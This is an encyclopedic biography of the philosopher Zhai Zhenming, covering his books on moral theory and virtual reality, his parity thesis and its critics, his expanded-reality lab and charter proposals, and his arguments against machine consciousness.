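# Zhai Zhenming: professional biography of a philosopher of virtual reality

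## Education and academic posts in the United States and China

Zhai Zhenming (翟振明, born 1957) is a Chinese philosopher who has also published under the name Philip Zhai. He works on ethics, the philosophy of mind and virtual reality (VR), a computer-generated environment that a person perceives and acts in as if present there. He trained as an engineer, took a doctorate in philosophy in the United States, taught at an American college in the late 1990s and became a professor at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou in 2000. His best-known work is *Get Real* (1998), a book on whether a complete virtual world would count as real. Readers of AI debates know him through essays he wrote from 2015 on. For example, Zhai and Peng Xiaoyun's *How Will "Strong Artificial Intelligence" Change the World?* (2016) says that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is only a tool, while a "strong" artificial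 intelligence would deserve the same rights and moral standing as a human being. By "strong", Zhai means conscious rather than highly capable.

Library catalogues list his work under two names, so a search for one can miss books filed under the other. His first book, *The Radical Choice and Moral Theory* (1994), is under "Zhai, Zhenming", and *Get Real* (1998) is under "Zhai, Philip 1957-". Both names refer to the same person. The author note to *Get Real* credits Philip Zhai with the earlier book, and a footnote in the 2016 essay lists the Chinese edition of *Get Real*, which Peking University Press published in 2007 under 翟振明, alongside the English original by "Zhai, Philip".

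### From engineering to philosophy

The author note in *Get Real* lists Zhai's engineering degree as a B.S. Lawrence Auld, who co-directed a laboratory for virtual reality and education at East Carolina University, also mentioned the degree in his June 1998 review of the book, reposted by Zhai (1998) as *VR Landmark*. The university, year and branch of engineering remain undocumented, as does the reason Zhai changed subject. Auld thought the combination of engineering and philosophy served Zhai well and credited him with "strong footholds in both the practical and the theoretical".

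Zhai's doctorate is better documented. The University of Kentucky's list of philosophy PhDs since 1986 includes him as one of four graduates in 1993. The list gives names and later jobs but not dissertation titles, and the subject of his dissertation is undocumented. The book he published a year later could be the dissertation in print, given the dates and the publisher's description of him as a young scholar "lately trained in a Western university", but neither Kentucky nor the publisher connects the two.

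### *The Radical Choice and Moral Theory*

Kluwer published that book in Dordrecht as volume 45 of Analecta Husserliana, a yearbook of research in phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Edmund Husserl, for whom the series is named, founded the movement at the start of the twentieth century. He asked what in experience lets a person perceive, remember or judge anything. One of his central ideas is intentionality, a mental state's property of being about something, as a fear is of a dog or a memory is of a house. Phenomenology does not look much like moral theory, and it enters Zhai's argument late.

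His question dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume noticed that moralists move from statements about what is the case to statements about what people ought to do without explaining the step. For example, the fact that a medicine would save a patient doesn't logically imply that the nurse ought to give it, without the added premise that one ought to save lives. A sceptic can then ask what supports this premise, since it is also an "ought". Either the justifications continue without end or they stop at an "ought" that nobody has justified.

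Zhai approached this through argument between speakers, starting from the work of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist. Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding, from getting one's way by threats or tricks. A speaker who tells someone that a rule is right has in effect offered to defend it with reasons if the listener objects. Habermas built discourse ethics from this idea. It holds that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open discussion. A few years after Zhai's book, Habermas (1998) acknowledged that moral commands lose their religious and metaphysical foundation once nobody can claim a God's-eye view. Discourse ethics also cannot treat the validity of a norm as a realist would, as a fact that holds whatever anyone could agree to.

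Argument appeals to someone with Hume's problem because it is a fact about human beings that has rules built into it. A person who offers reasons but forbids any reply is no longer arguing. So a careful description of argument seems to reveal norms that arguers have already accepted. But these norms bind only people who argue, and they give no reason to argue to someone who leaves a discussion or never joins one. "If you argue, you ought to listen" is safe enough, but Hume's gap reopens when we ask why anyone ought to argue.

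This seems to be where Zhai's "radical choice" comes in. According to the publisher's description, *The Radical Choice and Moral Theory* follows Habermas's conception of communicative action to its end and then makes radical choice the key to the passage from the descriptive to the normative. The main chapters follow the same order, beginning with communicative rationality and the justification of normative claims, followed by "The necessity of radical choice", a chapter on meaning, ideality and subjectivity, and finally "Radical choice fulfilled and the normative ought".

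The idea has roots in existentialism. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who could find no rule to settle the matter. The choice itself would determine which reason counted as stronger for him. If Zhai meant something similar, the choice would be whether to take part in justification at all, and no argument could settle it, because anyone who asks for an argument has already chosen to take part. The chapter titles fit this reading but do not prove it.

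A bare choice would still be a weak foundation, because people choose many things without putting anyone else under an obligation. Zhai turns to phenomenology for a stronger one. The publisher summarizes his final principle as the "phenomenological subjectivity of the intersubjective life-world", which he treats as the "arch-value" from which every other value derives. The life-world is Husserl's term for the everyday world of things, people and purposes that everyone inhabits before any science describes it, and it is intersubjective because people share it. Subjectivity here is what makes someone a subject, a being to whom things can appear and matter, and has nothing to do with taste or bias. Much of the argument that subjectivity is more than private is probably in the chapter on ideality. An ideal meaning, such as that of a theorem, is the same for everyone who grasps it, and two people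 can disagree about the theorem only because they share its meaning.

A sceptic could reply that even if nothing would have value in a universe without subjects, a condition of value need not be valuable itself, let alone the highest value. Concerts require air, for example, but that doesn't make air a musical achievement. Philosophers in Kant's tradition defend a similar step by arguing that whoever values anything already relies on the capacity to value, and so must respect it. If the reconstruction above is right, Zhai's version depends on a strong claim about radical choice, that a person who chooses to join the argument thereby endorses the standing of every subject as a subject, rather than merely finding it useful to talk.

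The publisher presented the book as a phenomenological answer to a question about justification that analytic philosophers, the mainstream in the English-speaking world, had raised. Zhai kept the book's concepts when he turned to virtual reality. In the table of contents for *Get Real* that Zhai (1998) posted in a *News Release*, one section is titled "Communicative Rationality as the Final Rule", and an entry below it refers to preventing relativism. Another section pairs meaning with ideality, as a chapter of the first book had. He also distinguishes three modes of subjectivity there, including the communicative.

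### Muhlenberg College

Zhai published *Get Real* while teaching at Muhlenberg College, a liberal arts college in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Auld described him as an assistant professor in June 1998, but he is "a professor of philosophy" in the book's author note. Auld's wording is safer to rely on, because Americans use "professor" for almost anyone on a college faculty, whereas "assistant professor" is a specific junior rank. The dates of the appointment are undocumented. Zhai was there in mid-1998, and his move to Guangzhou suggests that he left by 2000. He may have held other jobs in the five years between his doctorate and Auld's review.

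He did some of the book's publicity himself. In July 1998 he sent the contents and then Auld's review to Syndicate, an internet mailing list, describing the book as one about artistic creativity and ways of life in general. VR was then still a technology for specialists. Two decades later, the University of Glasgow's *The Philosophy of Virtual and Augmented Reality* described affordable and practical equipment as arriving. It distinguishes VR, the subject *Get Real* takes to its limit, from augmented reality. VR presents the user with surroundings entirely different from the actual ones, while augmented reality shows the actual surroundings with additions, such as a unicorn in the garden or a temperature reading for the room.

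### Sun Yat-sen University

In 2000 Zhai became a professor of philosophy at Sun Yat-sen University, also known in English as Zhongshan University, after Sun's Mandarin name, Sun Zhongshan. The year comes from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article *Philip Zhai*, which is weak evidence for a date. The post itself is better supported, by Kentucky's list and the author note to the 2016 essay. According to Wikipedia, Zhai also began writing philosophy in Chinese in 2000.

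His publications also moved from English to Chinese. Both of his 1990s books are in English. The Chinese edition of *Get Real* followed in 2007, and in 2015 Zhai and Li Feng published a paper in the Chinese journal 哲学研究 (*Philosophical Research*) on the difficulties of physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by physical facts. They argued that physicalists commit an error they called the fallacy of unity projection, a label Zhai had already used for a section of *Get Real*. In November of that year, he published an article in a magazine on high technology and industry. Its title ranks virtual reality above artificial intelligence as a disruptive force.

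Zhai wrote the 2016 essay with Peng Xiaoyun, a doctoral student in his department. The essay's author note lists Zhai as professor of philosophy and founder and director of the university's Human-Machine Interfacing Lab, where he built virtual environments. It gives his fields as the philosophy and technology of virtual reality, ethics, phenomenology and the philosophy of mind.

More than twenty years after the Kluwer book, Zhai was still working on its two subjects, and the phenomenology in particular shaped his views on machines. Zhai and Peng grant that a program may well pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. But they hold that this would have no bearing on intentionality or on qualia, the felt contents of experience, such as how red looks to the person seeing it.

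There is no record of whether Zhai still holds the professorship. The University of Kentucky's list of graduates describes him as "Professor, Sun Yat-Sen University". The list includes graduates of 2024, so the department has updated it fairly recently, but it promises only the most current information it has, and Zhai's entry is undated. In 2017 he turned 60, then the statutory retirement age for men in China, although universities there often keep senior professors on longer.

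## The 1998 book "Get Real" and its argument about virtual worlds

Rowman & Littlefield published *Get Real: A Philosophical Adventure in Virtual Reality* on 29 May 1998, ten months before *The Matrix* reached cinemas. Peking University Press published the Chinese edition in 2007 as 《有无之间》, roughly "Between Being and Non-being". Zhai was answering, among others, Jaron Lanier, the American computer scientist who popularized the term "virtual reality" and had called VR an illusion in an early interview. Zhai replied that "the virtual is no more illusory than the actual", and included Lanier's debut interview on VR as an appendix.

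According to Wikipedia, Zhai's claim concerns the "logical extreme" of VR. It does not depend on what the headsets of 1998 could do, so a headset that shows a convincing beach without the smell of the sea is not a counterexample. The publisher's description of his book lists three technologies that would have to work together to reach that extreme. Digital simulation computes the surroundings, sensory immersion delivers them to a person's senses, and functional teleoperation lets that person operate distant physical machinery. Zhai argues that the combination would re-create the whole universe as people perceive it.

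### Swapped senses and the principle of reciprocity

Zhai (1998) opens Part I with a VR game and a chapter called "What If Now". The thought experiments that matter most for his argument come next, in chapters on "cross-communication situations" and "interpersonal-telepresence". These experiments reroute people's senses and do not require a computer-generated world.

In a simple version of a cross-communication case, with names and places added for illustration, Anna is in a kitchen in Boston and Ben is on a beach in San Diego. Both have radio equipment on the nerves that link the brain to the eyes, ears, skin and muscles. When someone flips a switch, Anna's brain receives signals from Ben's sense organs and controls his muscles, while Ben's brain receives signals from Anna's sense organs and controls hers.

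For Anna, the kitchen disappears. She sees surf, feels sand underfoot and looks down at Ben's legs. If she decides to pick up a shell, Ben's hand closes on it and she feels its edge. If a passer-by asks where she is, she will say she is here, on the beach. She may remember the equipment and so know that her brain is still in Boston, but she now thinks of it as a faraway object, like a parked car. She could even fly to Boston in Ben's body and look at her own head from across the kitchen table. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett told a similar story in "Where Am I?" (1978), in which he looks at his own brain in a vat and can't manage to think of himself as being in the vat.

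Zhai called his telepresence chapter "I Am HERE!", and its lesson seems to be that a person's "here" is the centre of whatever space her senses present to her, wherever her brain is. Anna has changed places although her brain hasn't moved, and she is still Anna, with the same memories. Ben, now in the kitchen, has as good a reason to say "I am here" as Anna does. In a community where everyone lived this way, the subject of another chapter, nobody's surroundings would count as the normal ones.

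From these cases, Zhai draws what he calls the Principle of Reciprocity between Alternative Sensory Frameworks. A sensory framework is an organized way of perceiving a world, such as Anna's before or after the switch. According to the principle, all possible frameworks "have equal ontological status for organizing our experiences", provided that perception within them is coherent and stable to a certain degree. A thing's ontological status is whether, and in what way, it exists. The philosopher David Chalmers gives this wording of the principle in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds.

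A sceptic could say that Anna is in Boston, operating a body in California by remote control, and that her feeling of being on the beach is an illusion, like an amputee's feeling of a missing hand. The symmetry of the case doesn't refute this, because each brain has a location that an engineer could point to on a map. Zhai's best reply is that the engineer also reads the map through some sensory framework. Whether that reply is enough depends on how strong a conclusion he wants to draw from it.

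### Acting on the physical world from inside

Anna and Ben still have ordinary bodies to feed, as would anyone who moved permanently into a virtual world. Zhai takes up the physical side of such a life in Part II, which opens with a chapter on four sources of VR input. These sources matter because the signals that reach a person in VR need not all be invented by a programmer. For example, a virtual tree might be pure software, while the figure beside it follows another person's movements and a virtual valve takes its position from a sensor on a real valve in a power station.

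The next chapter is about controlling physical processes from cyberspace. If a woman in the virtual world sees that a power station valve is half shut and turns it, a robot in the station turns the real valve. The electricity keeps flowing, including to the servers that run her world. In principle, the inhabitants could farm, manufacture things and repair their own computers without ever leaving. Without teleoperation, they would depend on people outside to do this work. Zhai also has a chapter on cybersex and reproduction, so he seems to have wanted a population that could replace itself.

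Zhai then turns to "The Expansion beyond Necessity", which presumably covers what people could do in VR once they had secured their survival. Part II ends with a final and irreversible decision, probably to move into VR permanently.

### The parity thesis

In Part III Zhai discusses the ordinary rules for telling real things from illusions. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so people conclude that the bend is an illusion. Chalmers counts seven such rules in *Get Real*, including coherence within one sense, coherence across several senses and regularity over time. Zhai argues that VR can satisfy all of them. A virtual stick in virtual water could also look bent and feel straight, and the virtual world's inhabitants would distinguish the stick from its apparent bend just as anyone else does. They would have their own uses for the words "real" and "illusory". Anyone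 who wants to call the whole virtual world illusory needs a further rule that the physical world satisfies and the virtual world breaks.

Zhai's final rule is communicative rationality, the idea he had taken from Habermas for his first book. It probably covers cases where coherent experience isn't enough. One man's hallucination might stay stable for years, but other people can tell him they don't see it. In a shared virtual world, other people would see what he sees and could argue with him about what it was.

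He also holds that phenomenological descriptions are the same in both worlds, and that the fundamental questions of philosophy remain. For example, a philosopher who had spent her whole life in VR would still wonder whether she had free will. Zhai then uses the principle of reciprocity to argue for the parity thesis, which holds that if a complete virtual world is as coherent and stable as the physical one, the two have equal standing as reality.

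### The subject who stays the same

Zhai relies throughout on the idea that a person who enters VR remains the same person, just as Anna is the same person in the kitchen and on the beach. He calls the virtual and the actual reciprocal because both have the same relation to the person who perceives them, and he titled Part IV "All Are Optional Except the Mind".

This is a large assumption. If the mind is the activity of a brain, then at least one physical object is necessary, along with the blood supply that keeps it alive. Anna's trip to the beach would then be an event in a brain in Boston with unusual wiring, and the physical world would have a special status because it contains the subject. So Zhai needs a mind that isn't just another object inside a framework. This would explain why he spends Part IV on the philosophy of mind. One of its chapters attacks John Searle, an American philosopher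 who held that a pain in the foot is literally in the brain, as part of the body image that the brain forms. Another offers the conjecture that the square root of −1, a number that appears in the equations of quantum mechanics, is a "psy-factor". The parity thesis doesn't obviously need this conjecture.

A weaker assumption would be that someone's experience can continue while its source changes. Most physicalists could accept that, but it supports only the conclusion that a complete virtual world would seem as real as the physical one. Zhai argues for a stronger conclusion.

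### Can a world be equal to the world that runs it?

The weakest step in the argument is the move from swapped bodies to generated worlds. Anna's kitchen and Ben's beach are in the same physical world, and neither depends on the other to exist. A virtual beach depends on the servers that run it. It disappears if they lose power, but they keep running if someone deletes the beach.

Zhai's answer rests on the principle of reciprocity. People also know the server room only through a sensory framework. They see racks and feel warm air, and count these as real by the same rules that the virtual beach satisfies, so an engineer in the server room has no view from outside all frameworks. The inhabitants of the virtual world can also reach the servers through teleoperation, and could describe them in their own terms as the part of the world where a mistake makes the sky go dark.

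This is a good answer to someone who dismisses VR as mere appearance, but a poor one to the problem of the power cut. An inhabitant who investigated carefully would find that her sky depends on the racks but the racks don't depend on her sky, so the dependence is one-way in her framework too. Zhai's principle also grants equality only "for organizing our experiences", and things that are equal in that respect can differ in others. For example, a paper map and a phone can guide a walker equally well, but only the phone needs a charged battery.

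Zhai could close the gap by saying that being real is just appearing in a coherent and stable way. Chalmers reads him this way, as a kind of idealist, who thinks reality depends on the mind. More specifically, he reads Zhai as a phenomenalist, who explains an object's reality by the order among people's perceptions of it. Chalmers rejects the view because something beyond the appearances has to explain why they are orderly. For example, the virtual beach looks the same on Tuesday as it did on Monday because a server kept the data overnight, when nobody was looking.

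Chalmers offers this only as his own understanding of the principle. Zhai might have objected to being called an idealist, since phenomenologists don't all agree that objects consist of appearances. But if he isn't an idealist, he still has to explain why one-way dependence doesn't affect equal standing.

### Chalmers and the digital spoon

Chalmers reached a similar conclusion about VR by giving the hardware a central place. *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers, 2018) defends the view that virtual objects are real digital objects. His opponents think they are fictional, like the characters in a novel.

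One of Chalmers's arguments in *Le virtuel et le réel*, the paper's French translation, is about causes. A virtual coin can affect other virtual objects and what a user sees. These effects really come from a data structure on a computer, so the virtual coin is a digital object, roughly the data structure itself. Chalmers doesn't claim that it is round or made of metal in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a virtual rose is only "virtually red", meaning that it causes experiences of red under normal VR conditions, at present through a headset.

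In *The Matrix*, a child inside the simulation tells the hero that there is no spoon. Chalmers (2022) writes in *Reality+* that the child should have said there is a digital spoon. It is made of bits, much as a physical spoon is made of atoms, and both are real.

The power cut is not a problem for Chalmers, because he never denies that VR depends on the physical world. He grants that VR may be a second-level reality, inside the physical world and run by its processes, but he doesn't think this makes it second-class. On his view, which he calls structuralism, physical things get their character from patterns of cause and effect, and a computer can reproduce those patterns. He adds that VR could in principle end up on an equal footing with physical reality, but he needs only that the spoon is real and that life with it can be worth living. Zhai makes the stronger claim that the relation between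 the two worlds is reciprocal, which it can't be if one is inside the other.

Zhai and Chalmers are closer on how to live. Zhai's Part V separates meaning from happiness and refers to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society of contented but shallow people. Chalmers argues that people could lead fully meaningful lives in VR, against the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought it a mistake to plug into a machine that supplies any experience one likes. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 percent said they would not enter the machine and 13 percent said they would. But the experiences in Nozick's machine are scripted, while Zhai and Chalmers both have in mind worlds where people make choices and deal with one another.

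The bibliography of Chalmers's *Le virtuel et le réel* lists two books by Michael Heim, an American philosopher whose *Virtual Realism* also came out in 1998, but nothing by Zhai. Chalmers later discusses Zhai in the *Online Appendices*, where he quotes *Get Real* and credits it with a "more metaphysical version of virtual realism" than Heim's. He agrees with Zhai that VR need not be an illusion, but thinks this can be shown without idealism.

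### Champagne's objection

Marc Champagne, a philosopher at Kwantlen Polytechnic University in Canada, directed *The Virtual isn't Real* (2024) at Chalmers, but parts of its argument are more damaging to Zhai's position. Champagne grants that people might be unable to tell a simulation from reality at any given moment, though he finds five differences between them. Someone has to program the regularities of a virtual world and could change them, whereas nobody can change gravity. The physical world is older than any machine, and it will also outlast them all, since all technology eventually fails. VR can deceive the senses but can't feed anyone. Finally, VR is an artifact, and a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram rather than a kind of tiger.

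Some of these objections don't refute Chalmers's view, since a daughter is younger than her mother but just as real, and many real things are artifacts. The dispute about causes is harder to settle. Champagne denies that a digital fist in a video game causes anything when it "hits" a digital face. He compares the two to neighbouring houses that both get their electricity from the city, not from each other. Chalmers would answer that the data structures behind the fist and the face do interact, inside a real computer.

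Age and lifespan are a more serious problem for the parity thesis. Anna and Ben can trade places without making either place older than the other, but the physical world and a virtual one can't, because people had to build the machines first. Zhai could say that "first" also belongs to a framework, and that the inhabitants of VR might have their own history going back long before the servers. But Champagne has a good reply. Curators find out whether a painting is a forgery by tracing who has owned it rather than by looking harder at it, and the painting's origin stays the same even if everyone forgets it.

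Zhai deals better with the question of food. His inhabitants can grow real wheat by teleoperation, so they don't have to live on virtual bread. When they turn a virtual valve and a physical one turns with it, the causation is genuine even by Champagne's standards. But they can never leave the physical world behind, since they have to keep running it from inside the virtual one. Zhai later called virtual environments with this kind of link to physical things "expanded reality."

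## The Human-Machine Interfacing Lab and expanded reality

By the summer of 2016, Zhai was running the Human-Machine Interfacing Lab as well as teaching philosophy. The lab's Chinese name, 人机互联实验室, translates more literally as "human-machine interconnection laboratory", and 互联 ("interconnection") is also the first part of the Chinese word for the internet.

Zhai probably founded the lab in the mid-2010s. It existed by June 2016, when his essay with Peng came out. On 28 August he gave a public lecture, *From VR to ER, the subversion of human survival* (2016), for Future Forum, a Chinese organization that hosts talks on science. Future Forum's speaker profile says he had "recently" founded the lab. The exact year is undocumented, as are the lab's staff, its equipment and whether it still runs.

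The profile also credits Zhai with a project that Future Forum spells "Teleporsation" and calls "widely reported and well received". Speakers usually supply or approve such profiles, so this praise is closer to the lab's own account than to a press report, and the profile cites none of the reports. What the project did and what visitors to the lab experienced are also undocumented. The name could be a misprint for "teleportation" or a deliberate blend of that word with "sensation". Either would suit a project meant to make people feel they had moved somewhere else.

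### Operating a distant machine

Later work by other groups suggests what a person needs to act at a distance from inside a virtual environment. Wang, Shen and Lee (2024), in *Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics*, reviewed systems in which people control faraway robots through headsets and similar equipment. In their scheme, a virtual interface connects the operator's local environment to the robot's remote one.

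Suppose a woman in Guangzhou wants to use a robot to pick up a cup in New York. She puts on a headset and holds a controller, which track her head and hands. The headset could show her live video from the robot's cameras or a "digital twin", a computer model of the New York room that sensors keep up to date. When she closes her hand around the cup she sees, a computer turns the movement into commands for the robot's arm, and the robot grips the real cup. If she has a haptic device, which reproduces touch, she can feel some resistance against her palm.

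Distance limits how well this can work. Guangzhou and New York are about 13,000 kilometres apart, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to get there and back. A digital twin can hide part of the delay, because the woman's own computer redraws the room when she turns her head. But if she knocks the cup over, she still can't find out in less than 0.13 seconds. Zhai's thought experiments about swapped senses leave out this delay.

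Wang and colleagues also classify systems by the user's perspective, which matters for Zhai's argument about where a person is. A user who sees through the robot's cameras is in much the same position as Anna on Ben's beach, and might well say that she is in New York. If she instead watches the robot from across the virtual room, she is more like a puppeteer, and would probably say that she is in Guangzhou, controlling a robot in New York.

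### Expanded reality is not XR

Expanded reality (ER) is Zhai's term for virtual environments joined to the physical world, so that people inside can also act on physical things. He described the idea before he named it, in *Get Real*, where the inhabitants of a complete virtual world run power stations and grow food by teleoperation. The philosopher Chen Xiaoping credits Zhai with being the first to propose the concept explicitly, but Chen (2023), in *The Philosophical Basis of the Metaverse and Its Ethical Issues*, disagrees with him about its implications.

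The term is easy to confuse with "extended reality", or XR, the industry's umbrella label. *Social Grammars of Virtuality*, a digital publication that maps 1,457 social-science articles from 2022, counts virtual, augmented and mixed reality as XR. The confusion is worse in Chinese, where 扩展现实 is both Zhai's term and the usual translation of "extended reality".

A system can be XR without being ER, because XR refers to kinds of display, while ER depends on what people can do to the physical world from inside the system. A headset game in which the player fights dragons is XR but not ER, since the fighting moves nothing outside the game. An augmented-reality unicorn in the garden is also only XR, because it can't knock over a flowerpot. The robot in New York belongs to both categories, since the woman sees through a headset and the robot picks up a real cup.

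### How Zhai presented it to the public

Zhai's lecture was well timed, as Oculus and HTC had both started selling VR headsets to consumers that spring. In his title, he presents ER as the next step after VR and promises a "subversion of human survival", a fair description of a world where people earn their living and grow their food without leaving a virtual environment.

Future Forum advertised his joint session that day with tamer examples. In the summary of Zhai and Duan (2016), *Tremendous Changes that Brought by VR and ER*, a person in Guangzhou meets a friend from New York in the virtual world, people stay comfortably at home without missing conference calls, and anyone can travel the world immediately. Zhai's partner in the session, Duan Yongchao, was a media executive who also advised research institutes at Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies.

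None of these examples depends on the parity thesis. A conference call is useful even if the virtual meeting room is an illusion. Only the travel example comes close to what is distinctive about ER, and only if the traveller can do something when she arrives. Looking around a virtual Paris is VR, but buying a real loaf from a baker in the physical Paris, with a robot to carry it, would be ER.

### World-making ethics

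Zhai also proposed "world-making ethics", an ethics for the people who design and run virtual worlds. They choose how far people fall in those worlds and whether it hurts, so the inhabitants can ask them to justify those choices. Nobody chose the strength of gravity in the physical world, and Champagne used this difference to argue that the virtual isn't real.

Besides the physics, a designer decides whether a door can be locked from the inside, whether people can own things, and whether they can leave. The server operator may be able to listen to every conversation, since even a whisper passes through a computer. Doing the same in a physical town would require many hidden microphones.

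The operator of an ER system has more power over users than the operator of an ordinary game, because it also controls their access to physical things. If a company closes the account of someone who works in ER, she can lose not only her character and perhaps some money, as in a game, but also the ability to handle the physical objects she works with. If a whole population had moved in permanently, as *Get Real* imagines, whoever ran the system could cut off their food.

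### The "Great Charter"

Zhai called for a "Great Charter" (大宪章) for VR and ER because of this kind of power. The phrase is the Chinese name for Magna Carta, the 1215 document in which King John of England accepted limits on what he could do to his subjects. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had called for an online Magna Carta in 2014.

For Zhai and Peng, the problem is how to stop the few people who control a technology from using it to damage human freedom and dignity. They think new technology makes such abuse easier to commit and harder to notice. To remove a newspaper from a physical city, a censor has to seize the copies, and people will see the empty racks. In a virtual city, the operator could change one sentence in every copy overnight, and readers might think they had misremembered it.

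The charter would therefore bind the people who own or control the systems more than the people who use them. Zhai and Peng want to keep technology from becoming the monopoly of a few people's "power and capital", so their concern covers governments as well as companies. They ask for a technical safeguard, under which experts should study how a new technology changes the structure of society and use technical means to prevent hidden manipulation, and development should stay open to public view. They also ask for a "firewall" of humanistic ethics. Philosophers, artists and social scientists would take part in technical change, look for hidden moral problems and report them to scientists, engineers and companies.

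The first safeguard is more useful because outsiders who can inspect the software have some chance of discovering that the operator is editing newspapers. The second depends on companies listening. The barons of 1215 could enforce their charter, which allowed a committee of twenty-five of them to seize the king's castles if he broke his word. Zhai and Peng give philosophers a voice but no comparable power. A charter for virtual worlds would need some means of enforcement, such as a court that could order an operator to restore a user's access.

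China's government later took up some of the same concerns as Zhai and Peng. The Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for VR research and development, 虚拟现实技术研发伦理指引, in which it calls on developers to respect human dignity and autonomy and to protect privacy. These guidelines limit what developers may do, whereas Magna Carta limited the ruler. If a government ran a virtual world itself, the charter would have to bind the government too.

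The guidelines define virtual, augmented and mixed reality, as well as "virtual practice", which means training in safe, controlled simulations. They don't define ER, which lacks the main advantage of virtual practice. A trainee who opens the wrong valve in a simulation can start again, but the same mistake in ER may flood a real power station.

### Chen's criticism

Chen criticized Zhai in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* in 2023. Chen defines the metaverse as an expanded world in which the virtual and the real interact, which is close to Zhai's ER. But Chen thinks the real world has priority over the virtual one, and derives four ethical principles for the metaverse. A virtual world should be harmless and voluntary, people should be able to distinguish it from the real world, and nobody should duplicate human beings.

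Chen's criticism concerns the self. Zhai holds that each self is unique and "transcendental", Kant's term for something that makes experience possible and so isn't itself experienced. Chen argues that the real world embodies this uniqueness better, and that a virtual world can't embody it at all. Chen therefore concludes that Zhai is inconsistent in giving the two worlds equal rank, and that Zhai's world-making ethics faces a dilemma.

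Chen's ban on duplicating human beings suggests why a virtual world might fail to embody a unique self. A person has only one physical body, in one place at a time, but she could have five avatars, the figures that represent her in a virtual world, or share one with her brother. An operator could also copy her avatar as easily as any other file.

However, copying an avatar doesn't copy the person who uses it. If the operator duplicates a woman's avatar, there are two figures on the virtual beach but still only one woman. Zhai has no known published reply to Chen, but his premises allow him to argue that a physical body doesn't guarantee uniqueness either, since Anna can operate Ben's. He could also argue that if the self is transcendental, it isn't an object in any world, so neither the physical world nor the virtual one can contain it.

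The inference also needs the premise that a world which better expresses people's uniqueness has a higher standing as reality. It isn't clear why Zhai should accept this. People at a masked ball are hard to identify, but the ballroom is as real as the street outside.

Chen's case would be more troubling if an operator could copy a whole mind. Two copies might have the same memories, and each might insist that she was the original. Zhai could reply that the copies would not be conscious, since he argues in his writing on AI that ordinary software has no felt experience. But his defence would then depend on a disputed theory of consciousness. The reply also gives him no reason to oppose Chen's ban on duplication.

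So Chen hasn't shown that Zhai contradicts himself, although the real world may still have priority because virtual worlds depend on physical machines and not the reverse. The difference matters in practice in ER, where the inhabitants can reload virtual wheat if it fails but not real wheat.

World-making ethics can do without the parity thesis, which holds that a virtual world is equal to the real one. It could face a dilemma over that thesis. If the two worlds are equal, the maker of the virtual one has authority over an entire world, and it is hard to see who could have granted it. If the virtual world ranks lower, it is just a product, and the usual rules about safety and privacy might be enough. But a thing can depend on the outside world and still need rules of its own. A ship relies on ports for its fuel, yet there is good reason for special laws about captains, because passengers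 in the middle of an ocean can't walk away from a bad one. World-making ethics can rest on the same reason.

Zhai also has reason to accept, at least for ER, Chen's principle that people should be able to distinguish the virtual from the real. A virtual valve that controls a real one can look and feel exactly like a virtual valve that controls nothing, and anyone about to turn one for fun needs to know which kind it is.

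## How Zhai came to write about artificial intelligence

Zhai held that ordinary software has no felt experience before he wrote his essays on AI. This view comes from his criticism of physicalism, which he began in *Get Real* and resumed with Li Feng in the June 2015 issue of 哲学研究. When AlphaGo became front-page news in China the following year, Zhai already had an argument that a program could play brilliantly without feeling anything.

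### The fallacy of unity projection

Someone who watches a red ball bounce sees its colour, shape and movement together, and hears the thud as coming from the ball. Different parts of the brain process these features, and each neuron responds only to the signals that reach it. Physicalists have to explain how so many separate events make up one experience.

Zhai and Li think physicalists commit the fallacy of unity projection. This fallacy seems to occur when a researcher sees many separate events in a brain as a single pattern, and then credits the brain with a unity that exists only in the researcher's own mind. For example, if ten thousand football spectators each hold up a coloured card, a man across the pitch might see a portrait of the team's captain. Nobody holding a card sees the portrait, and nothing in the stand combines the colours into a face, because the man does that himself.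 He would be wrong to conclude that the stand is experiencing the captain, and on this view physicalists make the same mistake about neurons. The American psychologist William James made a related point in 1890, when he wrote that if twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

A physicalist could reply that the cards are a poor model of a brain because they don't affect one another. When a driver sees a child run into the road and hears someone shout, her brain combines the two in one decision to brake, whether or not a neuroscientist is watching. So the brain has at least one kind of unity that no observer projects onto it. Zhai would probably answer that this is the unity of a clock, a series of local pushes, and that it leaves out what it is like to see and hear at the same time. That returns the two sides to their disagreement about qualia.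 Zhai and Li have a good case against treating a pattern on a brain scan as an experience, but it is harder to show that no arrangement of neurons could ever be one.

The argument also explains Zhai's interest in quantum mechanics. In classical physics, a complete description of every part of a system, including where each part is, also completely describes the whole. Entangled particles are an exception. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins always turn out opposite when measured along the same direction, although on the standard view neither had a definite spin beforehand. The pair has a property that is missing from any list of facts about each electron, and nobody had to project it. In *Why Invasive Brain-Computer Interface Technology is Dangerous*, Zhai (2023) mentions the American physicist Henry Stapp just before discussing the fallacy. Stapp argued that quantum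 mechanics has a natural place for consciousness, unlike classical physics.

It is doubtful that any of this happens in a brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states would break down in a warm brain within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of quantum theories of mind dispute his assumptions. Even if they are right, a pair of entangled electrons presumably feels nothing, so entanglement could be only part of an explanation.

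### Virtual reality before AI

In November 2015, Zhai published a magazine article titled 《虚拟现实比人工智能更具颠覆性》 ("Virtual Reality Is More Disruptive than Artificial Intelligence"). Ranking VR above AI makes sense if AI is a tool and VR is a possible world. For example, a self-driving car would spare a commuter the driving, but someone who worked in expanded reality might not commute at all. Seven months later, Zhai and Peng applied a similar standard to the ethical problems of AI, which they described as a collection of old problems and so not completely "subversive".

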